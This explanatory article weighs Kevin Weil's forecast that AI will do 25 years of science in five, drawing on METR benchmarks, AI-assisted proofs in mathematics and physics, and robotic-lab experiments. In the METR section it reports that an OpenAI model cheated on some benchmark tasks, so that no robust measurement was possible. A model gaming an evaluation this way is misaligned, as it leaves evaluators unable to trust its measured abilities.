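# Kevin Weil's argument that AI will compress decades of scientific progress into a few years

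## What did Weil claim, and why did he expect it?

Kevin Weil led OpenAI for Science, a group at the AI company OpenAI, from September 2025 to April 2026. In talks and podcasts during those months, he argued that AI could let scientists do the next 25 years of research in five, so that by 2030 the world would have the science otherwise expected in 2050. He meant frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025.

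Weil studied physics and mathematics at Harvard and took a master's degree in physics at Stanford, then left his doctorate in theoretical particle physics to work at startups. He said in *EP 15* (2026) of the podcast Accelerate Science Now that he left because a particle theorist may wait decades for somebody to build the collider that tests an idea, and he feared working for 40 years without changing anything. He later ran product teams at Twitter and Instagram, co-founded Facebook's Libra cryptocurrency project and was a president at the satellite company Planet Labs. In 2024 he joined OpenAI as chief product officer, in charge of turning its models into products such as ChatGPT.

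### OpenAI for Science

Weil (2025) announced the new group in a thread on X on 2 September 2025. Its goal was to build "the next great scientific instrument". He planned to hire a few academics who were world-class in their fields, good at explaining science and "completely AI-pilled" (already convinced of what AI can do). Serious work seems to have begun a little later, since he said in early February 2026 that he had been working on it for three or four months.

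The group had practising mathematicians, physicists and biologists on staff to improve the models by teaching them. Its other job was to build tools. On 27 January 2026 OpenAI released Prism, a free online workspace for writing papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language scientists use for documents with many formulas. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), the model GPT-5.2 works inside the document, with access to its equations, references and the structure of its argument. It can revise text, look up related papers and turn a photographed whiteboard into code. These features help with writing up research, which is a modest part of the work, and OpenAI called Prism an early step.

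Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Weil announced on 17 April 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. The company split his division among its other research teams and moved Prism and its staff to Codex, its coding product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*.

OpenAI kept this ambition after the team ended. In July 2026, its *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) said that frontier AI can help "compress decades of scientific progress into years". The same announcement pledged support for the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme with the much smaller target of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

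### How the wording changed

Weil's wording grew firmer over about four months. In November 2025, in *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), an episode of the OpenAI Podcast, he asked whether his group, whose mission was to accelerate science, could help scientists do the next "say, 25 years" of research in five. This was a goal, and "say" suggests that 25 was a round figure. When the host asked what they would see in five years, Weil called the question "so hard" and began with the next twelve months. He expected profound changes in fields where the work happens on paper or on a computer, and the first signs of change in the life and physical sciences.

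At Cisco's AI Summit on 3 February 2026, Weil said that if 25 years of science fit into the next five, people would be "sitting there in 2030 with the technology and the science of 2050" (*Enterprise & AI*, 2026). He described what success would bring but didn't say how likely it was. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, understandably reported this as a claim that AI could compress scientific progress roughly fivefold. Weil's statement also went further than the one on the podcast because it included technology, and a discovery becomes technology only after somebody has built it, tested it and got it into use.

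Weil made the forecast a month later, on 4 March, in a public lecture for UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery* (2026). He now thought it "very plausible" that scientists would be doing the science of 2050 in 2030. A few sentences later he called this "an incredibly exciting goal", so he presented it as both a forecast and a target. He did not put a probability on "very plausible" or define a year's worth of science. Counting papers, approved drugs or major discoveries would each give a different result, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether he had been right.

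Weil has made narrower claims since leaving OpenAI. In October 2026 he launched Warp Sciences, a drug-chemistry startup. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying then that frontier models were "not yet changing the world" in that area as they were in software engineering and mathematics, because the field depends so heavily on experiments and the models need to see the data. This does not contradict a forecast for 2030, but it fits badly with his February claim that chemistry was among the fields where AI was already getting past the limits of human knowledge. a16z's *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026) was posted in June but looks like a recording of a talk he gave while still at OpenAI, so it is poor evidence of his later views.

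### From barely working to indispensable

Weil says he was convinced by a meeting in late 2024 with Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Spears showed him a conversation about fusion with the model o1-preview, in which the questions rose from undergraduate level to the sort a 20-year veteran of the laboratory might ask. The model kept answering correctly. Spears said he could have worked out every answer himself, but it would have taken him days.

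The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer, using extra computing power. Weil told the UCLA audience that GPT-4o got 9% of the problems right on a leading high-school mathematics contest in mid-2024, and that o1 got 74% about six months later.

According to Weil, GPT-5 had begun to prove new results by the autumn of 2025. He said these were perhaps not yet things that humans could not do, only "things that humans have not done". He took them seriously because of a pattern he had seen at OpenAI. At first, no model can do a task. Then some model succeeds perhaps 5 or 10% of the time. Six to twelve months later, the success rate is 60 or 80% and people would not think of doing the task without AI. Weil gave these figures to startup founders in a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of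 Scientific Discovery*, though at Cisco he put the last step at three to six months. He told the founders that frontier science was in the middle phase.

That phase is easy to miss, and Weil explained why with the idea of a pass rate, the share of independent attempts at a problem that a model gets right. If the pass rate is 5%, a researcher who tries three times has an 86% chance of seeing three failures, and will probably decide that the problem is too hard for the model. Weil guessed that about ten tries would make a success more likely than not, but ten independent tries give only a 40% chance of at least one success, and it takes 14 to pass 50%. The correction doesn't change his point that models may already be able to solve problems their users have given up on. But more attempts help only if somebody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, and at UCLA Weil put this kind of checking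 first among the things AI still struggles with.

The pattern may be unreliable because it comes from memory. People are more likely to remember the abilities that took off than one that stayed at 5% for three years.

Weil's favourite example was software. He said that at the start of 2025, a programmer who let AI write most of their code was an early adopter, and that by the end of the year, one who didn't was falling behind. He expected the same shift in science in 2026. He repeated the comparison on the Latent Space podcast, in *Prism* (2026), and in a January interview with MIT Technology Review, from which The Decoder took its headline, *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. OpenAI included a version of the comparison in the Prism announcement.

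This is reasonable as a forecast about working habits, and Weil told the Cisco audience that he did not expect AI to have "solved science" by the end of the year. But the 25-in-5 claim is about output, and a profession can change its tools within twelve months without producing five times as much. When Weil told the software story, he gave no figure for how much more the programmers got done. Software is also a favorable case, because a programmer can run code and often learn within seconds whether it works.

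### Why he expected the progress to continue

Weil often told audiences that today's model is "the worst AI model that you will ever use". That is very probably true, but it would be true even if models improved by only 1% a year, so it doesn't show how fast they will improve. He added that OpenAI had stronger models in-house than any it had released, and was training even better ones.

Weil based the speed he expected on a chart from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks each model's time horizon. To measure it, METR gives people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit. They succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results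 to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need far less time, or more.

Weil told the UCLA audience that the chart showed how long a task a model "can consistently do". This overstates the headline figure, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time. METR's figure for 80% success is far lower. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on its list, at 14 and a half hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. A scientist who wanted to hand over work without worrying about it would care more about the 80% figure.

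He was right about the shape of the curve. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper introducing the method, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly two hours for o3 and around 12 hours for Opus 4.6, somewhat below the February estimate. The paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If anything, the pace then picked up. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Its author expected growth to return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027.

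Since then the models have become too capable for the test to measure well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In June METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays METR's estimates of about 11 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The models were plainly very capable by then, but the chart could no longer show how fast they were improving.

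The chart is even less closely tied to science, because its tasks have answers that people already know how to grade, and METR was still studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact. The chart is good evidence that models would take on longer technical work, but the number five can't be derived from it or from the earlier steps of Weil's argument.

### Where the time would be saved

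Weil was more concrete about how research is done, and he often began with literature search. A model can search by idea rather than by keyword, as a search engine does, so it can find earlier work under a different name or in a different language. One researcher in high-dimensional optimization was sure that someone had already had his idea, but he couldn't find any earlier work on it. GPT-5 found a doctoral thesis written in German, from what Weil remembered as economics or some other distant field.

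Models also let a scientist try more things. Weil gave the example of a researcher who explores ten approaches in an hour, when two would have taken a week. The phrase he repeated most came from a linguist who studies the calls of sperm whales, who called AI "a metal detector for hypotheses". Scientists have more ideas than they can test, and a model helps them choose which to pursue. Models also make it easier to work outside one's specialty. A winner of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, told Weil he was going back through decades of his own papers to follow up leads he had dropped because they fell outside his field.

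Weil also listed long calculations, new proofs and, further off, laboratories in which a model designs experiments, robots run them and the results go back to the model. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) collected cases of the first few kinds, including several new results in mathematics. In most of these cases, an expert guides the model. Weil said he could not use the same model to do anything like the physics that his colleague Alex Lupsasca, a black hole specialist, could do with it.

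Weil said in *EP 15* that OpenAI wanted 100 scientists to win 100 Nobel Prizes with its technology, rather than to win one itself. He told MIT Technology Review that the goal was faster science, which did not require an "Einstein-level" rethinking of a field. At UCLA, he said AI was "definitely not there yet" for inventions such as general relativity, though he thought it would get there one day.

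The lower bar is slightly at odds with the idea of doing 25 years of science in five. The years from 1900 to 1925 included both of Einstein's theories of relativity and the beginnings of quantum mechanics. If the next 25 years would have produced comparable ideas, doing that work in five means having those ideas sooner, and by Weil's own account of the models in 2026, people would have to supply them.

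## Did his examples from mathematics and physics hold up?

Most of Weil's evidence that AI had begun to do new science came from mathematics and theoretical physics, where researchers can get results without waiting for laboratory experiments. One of his first public examples was wrong. The later ones were mostly sound but modest, and by the end of 2026 AI had gone far beyond them.

### The ten "unsolved" problems

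The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some minor and some famous. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" problems from the list and made partial progress on eleven more.

*Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom's reply, which called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. The post's phrase "previously unsolved" was therefore false, though "found solutions" could generously be taken to mean a search. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". According to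 The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that OpenAI's researchers were "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil's post disappeared, and colleagues who had repeated the claim apologised.

Bloom thought the search was impressive enough without the exaggeration. A month later, in *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead*, Weil similarly argued that finding earlier work on a problem also accelerates science, since a scientist can learn from it instead of starting again. His colleague Lupsasca had pasted an odd equation from his own research into ChatGPT, which identified it and pointed him to a paper he hadn't known about. Such searches save time, but the original post was still wrong, because people had already solved the ten problems.

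### The case studies of November 2025

Better evidence came on 20 November in a paper that Weil co-wrote, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025). It describes about a dozen cases in which GPT-5 helped with research, including some in biology. Seven of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI. The authors chose cases in which GPT-5 had contributed something, and had no comparison group of similar problems that people tackled without it. The paper can therefore show that GPT-5 sometimes did useful research, but not how often it did so or how much time it saved on average. The authors acknowledged that GPT-5 makes confident mistakes and defends them, and that small changes in a prompt can change the result.

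One of the cases is harder to dismiss as a selected success. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro on a question about gradient descent, a standard method for finding a function's lowest point by taking repeated steps downhill. A recent paper had examined how long the steps can be if no step is to lower the function by more than the step before it. The answer depends on L, which measures how sharply the function's slope can change. The paper's first version proved that steps of up to 1/L always meet this condition and that steps above 1.75/L can violate it. The second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/L meet it.

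Bubeck gave the model only the first version and asked it to improve the result. After about 17 and a half minutes, it produced a proof for steps of up to 1.5/L. The proof shows that the gain from one step exceeds the gain from the next by at least (1.5/L − step size) times a squared quantity, so the difference cannot be negative when the step size is 1.5/L or less. Bubeck checked the proof and checked that the model had not looked up the second version online. He estimated that most experts would have needed a few days. This was his first experiment of this kind, so he hadn't selected it from many failed attempts. However, the paper's human authors had already proved a better result than the model's.

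The paper also contains four new mathematical results:

- a solution to an Erdős problem
- limits on how well online algorithms can perform (these must act before they have seen all their input)
- inequalities about how often small patterns occur in tree-shaped networks
- an answer to a problem on dynamic networks from a conference on learning theory

The human authors verified all four results. OpenAI researchers worked on all but the one on online algorithms, which came from Christian Coester at Oxford. The paper calls the four "modest in scope", and Weil said on the podcast that a couple were small and a couple could probably have been papers on their own. That seems fair, and the results were a big improvement on the October post.

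Lupsasca's test on black holes shows how much the result could depend on the person asking. He had recently found new symmetries in an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. A symmetry here is a transformation that turns solutions of the equation into other solutions. When he asked GPT-5 Pro what the symmetries were, it wrongly answered after five minutes that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, he first gave it the same problem in empty, flat space, which is much easier, and it solved that in ten minutes. He then repeated the original question in that session, and it found the right answer in 18 minutes.

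Lupsasca pointed out that flat space was the obvious place to start and that he had started there himself. But he could tell that the first answer was wrong because he already knew the right one. A physicist with a new question might have believed the model and dropped the idea. The paper suggests that such help could cut the time from idea to publishable result from months to days, but this test is weak evidence for that because Lupsasca had already solved the problem.

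### Low-hanging fruit and First Proof

In the winter that followed, mathematicians outside OpenAI used GPT-5.2 to work on the Erdős problems. Weil said in *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, his UCLA lecture of March 2026, that they quickly settled 20 or 30. Some of these solutions were new proofs and others were already in the literature, so his total doesn't show how many problems AI was the first to solve. He called the problems "pretty low-hanging fruit" and repeated an assessment by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, that such problems may have gone unsolved more for lack of attention than for lack of intelligence.

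Tao's point matters for Weil's claim that AI will compress 25 years of science into five. A question can stay open for decades because hardly anyone has tried it, so a model that can try every such question will solve some even if it is no better than a good mathematician. This is still progress, but it ends once the easy questions are solved.

The First Proof test in February 2026 avoided both problems. A group of mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research, in fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They had answered each with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online. They then posted encrypted copies of the answers and gave everyone a week to try the questions. The AI had to work without human guidance.

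OpenAI entered an unreleased model and at first believed it had solved six questions. Somebody quickly showed that one proof was wrong, and OpenAI lowered its claim to five. At UCLA Weil still said "we believe" about those five, so the score was OpenAI's own rather than an independent grader's. He also called the questions "open research problems", though the people who set them had already solved them. Still, some outsiders had bet that nobody would solve more than two. If the five proofs are right, they counter the objection that models only retrieve published work. Weil doubted that any mathematician could have answered five questions from such different fields in a week.

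### Two cases from physics

The best example in Weil's lecture was about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force inside protons and neutrons. Physicists work out how likely an interaction is by calculating its scattering amplitude. Each gluon has a positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin relative to its direction of travel. For decades, physicists had assumed that the amplitude was zero if only one gluon differed in helicity from the rest. Andrew Strominger, a theorist at Harvard, suspected that this was wrong for certain arrangements of the particles.

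To prove it, he wanted a formula that worked for any number of gluons, but the calculations became unmanageable. The expression had one term for three gluons, two for four and eight for five. Strominger and two collaborators arranged to spend a week at OpenAI working on it with Lupsasca, Strominger's former student. By Weil's account, Lupsasca tried GPT-5.2 Pro while they were still on the plane. It guessed a compact formula for any number of gluons but could not prove it. A stronger internal model then proved it before they got off, and the physicists spent the week checking the work and preparing a paper. A second paper followed within weeks, extending the method to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

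The AI made a large contribution here by finding and proving the pattern, the step on which the physicists were stuck. But nobody would have asked for the formula if the physicists hadn't suspected that the textbooks were wrong. They also checked the result themselves, so its first confirmation came from its own authors.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, raised a serious objection to another physics result, a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from GPT-5. The idea was meant to provide a test for nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, in which adding two solutions together no longer gives another solution. Oppenheim said GPT-5 had instead proposed a test for nonlocal theories, in which an event in one place can directly affect another far away. If he is right, the model gave a plausible answer to a different question,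 and neither the author nor the journal's referees noticed.

### Checking becomes the slow part

Mistakes like that matter more when people ask a model the same thing many times, as Weil advised for hard problems. At a 5% pass rate, it takes fourteen independent tries to have a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). Those tries produce about 13 wrong answers on average, and somebody has to recognise them as wrong. Weil said it is hard to tell a correct proof of something new from an almost correct one. A model may rely on a lemma (a smaller result used as a step) that does not exist or does not support the step it is used for.

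Weil gave the UCLA audience a hypothetical example with larger numbers, in which a model is run on all 700 or so open Erdős problems. It produces no solution for 500 and a proof for each of the other 200, but only about 30 of the proofs are correct. Mathematicians must then find subtle errors in the other 170, checking between six and seven proofs for every correct one. Doubling the computing power would double the number of attempts without adding anyone to check them. Weil concluded that the bottleneck was moving from attention to verification.

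His proposed remedy was Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Every step in a Lean proof must follow from definitions, axioms or results Lean has already accepted, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. In Weil's example, the model would translate its own 200 proofs into Lean and drop the ones that failed, so people might need to look at only a handful. Some correct proofs might also be dropped because the model failed to translate them. Translation gets easier as more people use Lean, because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains, results added to its shared library remain available to everyone who comes later.

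People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would pass every automatic test. Oppenheim complained about a similar error in physics, where no equivalent of Lean would have caught it.

### From March to November 2026

Weil told the UCLA audience that no model had yet solved a problem on the scale of the Millennium Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. He added that he didn't think it would take very long, and he was right. Six months later, on 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of them.

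The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together and reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports Bubeck's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

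OpenAI's staff partly steered the work by giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moving agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passing useful ideas between groups. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof also relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had taken an approach that most specialists were not using. They built a solution from an infinite series of layers, but their method needed a badly behaved force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. In March Weil had said that the hardest problems would probably need an unconventional idea and that models were poor at having them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already supplied much of the unconventional idea behind this proof.

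Credit was also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced AI-assisted proofs of closely related results hours earlier, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work with its models. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen that work before its release. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. By then it had become customary to check proofs in Lean, and Buckmaster and Alpöge held back one further result because its Lean check had not finished (Computational Complexity, 2026).

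A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, then withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on only about 9% of them. According to a November post on the Xena Project blog, which covers formal proof, about 45% of the papers have Lean code. The other 400 or so need human readers, which is close to the situation Weil had imagined in March. The three withdrawals in one day are little indication of how many errors remain in those papers.

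On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Lupsasca had also begun with an easier version of his problem a year earlier, but unlike him, Alpöge did not have the answer in advance.

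The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long and would take a person 197 days to read at one line a second without a break. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

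These results settle some of the doubts about Weil's early examples. Mathematicians had worked on one of the problems for about 90 years and on the other for 167, so neither was neglected. Both were also far harder than anything in the 2025 paper. And Lean can do most of the checking, at least for results that somebody has formalised.

The proofs have been hard to understand. Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematics and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, 2026). Mathematicians told Brumfiel that they weren't learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution either (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). This may change. By October, human experts had managed to unpack an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis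 (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

Weil ranked inventing a new field above even solving a Millennium Problem. His examples were general relativity, Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and the Langlands program, which links distant areas of mathematics. Nobody has shown AI inventing a field. In both of the great results of 2026, AI answered a question that people had posed long before. The Riemann proof may contain ideas that could start a new field, but somebody would first have to find them in 17 million lines of code.

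## Can laboratory science speed up fivefold?

A mathematician can test an idea by checking a proof, and a computer can now do much of the checking. Biologists and chemists usually have to run an experiment. The 25-in-5 claim therefore depends heavily on how much AI can speed up laboratory work.

### What the claim requires

Doing 25 years of science in five would require an average pace five times today's. If the pace rose steadily, it would have to reach nine times today's by the end, because the average of one and nine is five. The first year would then produce only 1.8 years' worth of science at today's pace, and the last year 8.2. A modest first year would therefore not refute Weil's claim.

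Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by less. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those steps become. A project might have six months of reading, analysis and writing and four months of laboratory work. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 months instead of ten, a speed-up of about 2.2. If AI makes that part instant, the laboratory work still takes four months, so the speed-up is 2.5.

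For a fivefold gain, the accelerated steps must account for at least 80% of the original research time, even if AI reduces the time they take to zero. If they become ten times faster, they must account for about 89%.

Laboratory fields are a long way from that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) summarises a November study in which the AI company Anthropic put physical work at about 40% of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science, the same share as in the example above. Anthropic estimated that these fields would produce three to four times as much if AI did everything except the physical work, compared with 15 to 16 times as much for computing, mathematics and statistics. The estimate for laboratory fields is below five, and it is higher than 2.5 partly because it measures how much research a fixed budget would produce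 rather than how long one project takes.

Anthropic's model gives 1.41 times the output in chemistry and 1.96 times in computing if the AI of autumn 2026 is widely adopted. The model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, or the quality of the hypotheses. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, says AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, with a median of 38%. Putting 38% into the formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.6 times.

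The optimists' best reply is that the formula only holds if scientists keep doing the same steps in the same order. AI could run experiments in parallel, replace some with simulations, or choose better ones so that fewer are needed. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) lists choosing the most promising experiments among the uses of the company's models. If AI made the six months of desk work instant and also halved the four months in the laboratory, the project would take two months instead of ten, a fivefold speedup.

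But somebody has to show that AI can remove that much laboratory work. Running experiments in parallel helps less when each depends on the result of the one before, and simulations help only if they are accurate. Biologists would like a virtual cell, a computer model good enough to stand in for a living one. Weil said in his March 2026 UCLA lecture, *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, that he knew of no good virtual cell and doubted that one would arrive soon.

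### An AI in charge of a robotic laboratory

Weil's main example from biology was an experiment that OpenAI ran with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose autonomous lab uses software to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. OpenAI announced the results on 5 February 2026 in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*.

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with machinery taken out of cells, so nobody has to keep the cells alive. The ingredients are expensive and there are very many ways to combine them. GPT-5's task was to find a mixture that made protein more cheaply, and the work went round in a loop:

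1. GPT-5 proposed a large batch of mixtures, and software checked that the laboratory could actually make them.
2. Ginkgo's robots combined the liquids, incubated them and measured how brightly they glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter sample contains more of it.
3. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, formed new hypotheses and designed the next batch.

The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, according to R&D World. SynBioBeta reports that the cost of the ingredients fell 40%, from a previous best of $698 per gram of protein to $422. The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27% increase in yield per litre.

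People had chosen the problem, the protein and the measure of success, and during the experiment they prepared and loaded materials and improved the laboratory's protocols. The robots could test thousands of mixtures side by side, but OpenAI described six rounds in all, so GPT-5 got new results to learn from only about once a month. Weil told the UCLA audience that more computing power and more robotic laboratories would let the system do more at once. They would, but they would not necessarily make each round shorter.

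The problem was also well suited to AI. The process already worked, the goal was a single number, and a machine could read the result from the brightness of a sample. A biologist who wants to know why a disease develops may not know what to measure, and has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that AI can run long, well-defined searches, but much weaker evidence about discovery. OpenAI had also tested only one protein.

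Most laboratories are also harder to automate than this one. According to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, standard automation equipment can handle only about 5% of ordinary bench instruments. The rest were designed for human hands. The article describes Medra, a San Francisco company trying to get round this with general-purpose robot arms that have cameras near their grippers and can use the same instruments as a person. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

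### From an explanation to a drug

The November 2025 paper on GPT-5 that Weil co-wrote includes a case from immunology. Derya Unutmaz, of the Jackson Laboratory, had treated immune cells with a glucose-like molecule and spent months trying to explain the resulting changes. He showed GPT-5 Pro an unpublished chart of the results. Within minutes, the model suggested that the molecule was interfering with how the cells attached sugars to proteins, and it proposed an experiment to test this.

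The model shortened the step from a puzzling result to a plausible explanation, which can be one of the slowest in biology. It did not shorten the experiment behind the chart, and testing the explanation still required cells and a laboratory. Like the paper's other cases, this one was a selected success.

Andy Cooper, a chemist at the University of Liverpool who works on robotic laboratories, was more doubtful. He told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that his group had not yet found that language models were fundamentally changing how science is done, though he thought they had a place. His group's later results are a little more encouraging. *Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed Loop Experiments* compares language models with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment from the results so far. In some cases a language model alone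 beat both Bayesian optimisation and a combination of the two. This supports the optimists' point about choosing better experiments, at least for searches through a large set of chemical options.

In December 2025, OpenAI released FrontierScience, a benchmark meant to measure scientific ability more broadly. One part has short, olympiad-style science questions, and the other has research tasks that scientists wrote and that OpenAI grades against a detailed rubric. GPT-5.2, then the best model on the test, scored 77% on the first part and 25% on the second. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, so those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of ability in the laboratory, because the models answer in writing and never handle an experiment.

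More recent evidence comes from protein design, where laboratory tests did check the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how its general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step towards some drugs. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and pick candidates. The proteins showed signs of binding across five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

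Anthropic had reported a higher rate in August. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that between 22% and 35% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, and that 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design. The companies used different targets and methods, so the gap doesn't show that Claude is the better designer.

A hit rate of 11% is very useful when a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design independently had an 11% chance of binding, testing 26 would give a 95% chance that at least one binds. Anthropic says that designing such proteins used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. A fivefold speed-up is believable for this step.

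A protein that binds its target is still a long way from being a medicine. It may be toxic, break down too quickly or have no effect on the disease. Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, shows how long the last stage takes. The company announced in September 2026 that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

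That would be late 2029 or 2030, so this stage alone would take up most of Weil's five years, even for a drug that already exists. AI can help by picking drugs less likely to fail or by finding patients sooner, but doctors still have to wait to see whether a treatment works and whether it does harm. Weil could reply that his claim is about science, and that scientists will have made the discovery long before a regulator approves the drug. This is a fair defence of his original claim, but not of the version he gave at Cisco, where he also promised the technology of 2050.

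### What scientists say AI has saved them

Laboratory examples show what AI can do at its best. A study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech gives a broader picture of how scientists were using it by September 2026. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined three sources:

- about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, from which they picked out scientific work
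- an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures
- a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain

Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving said they saved almost seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this average excludes everyone else, so the figure for all scientists must be lower.

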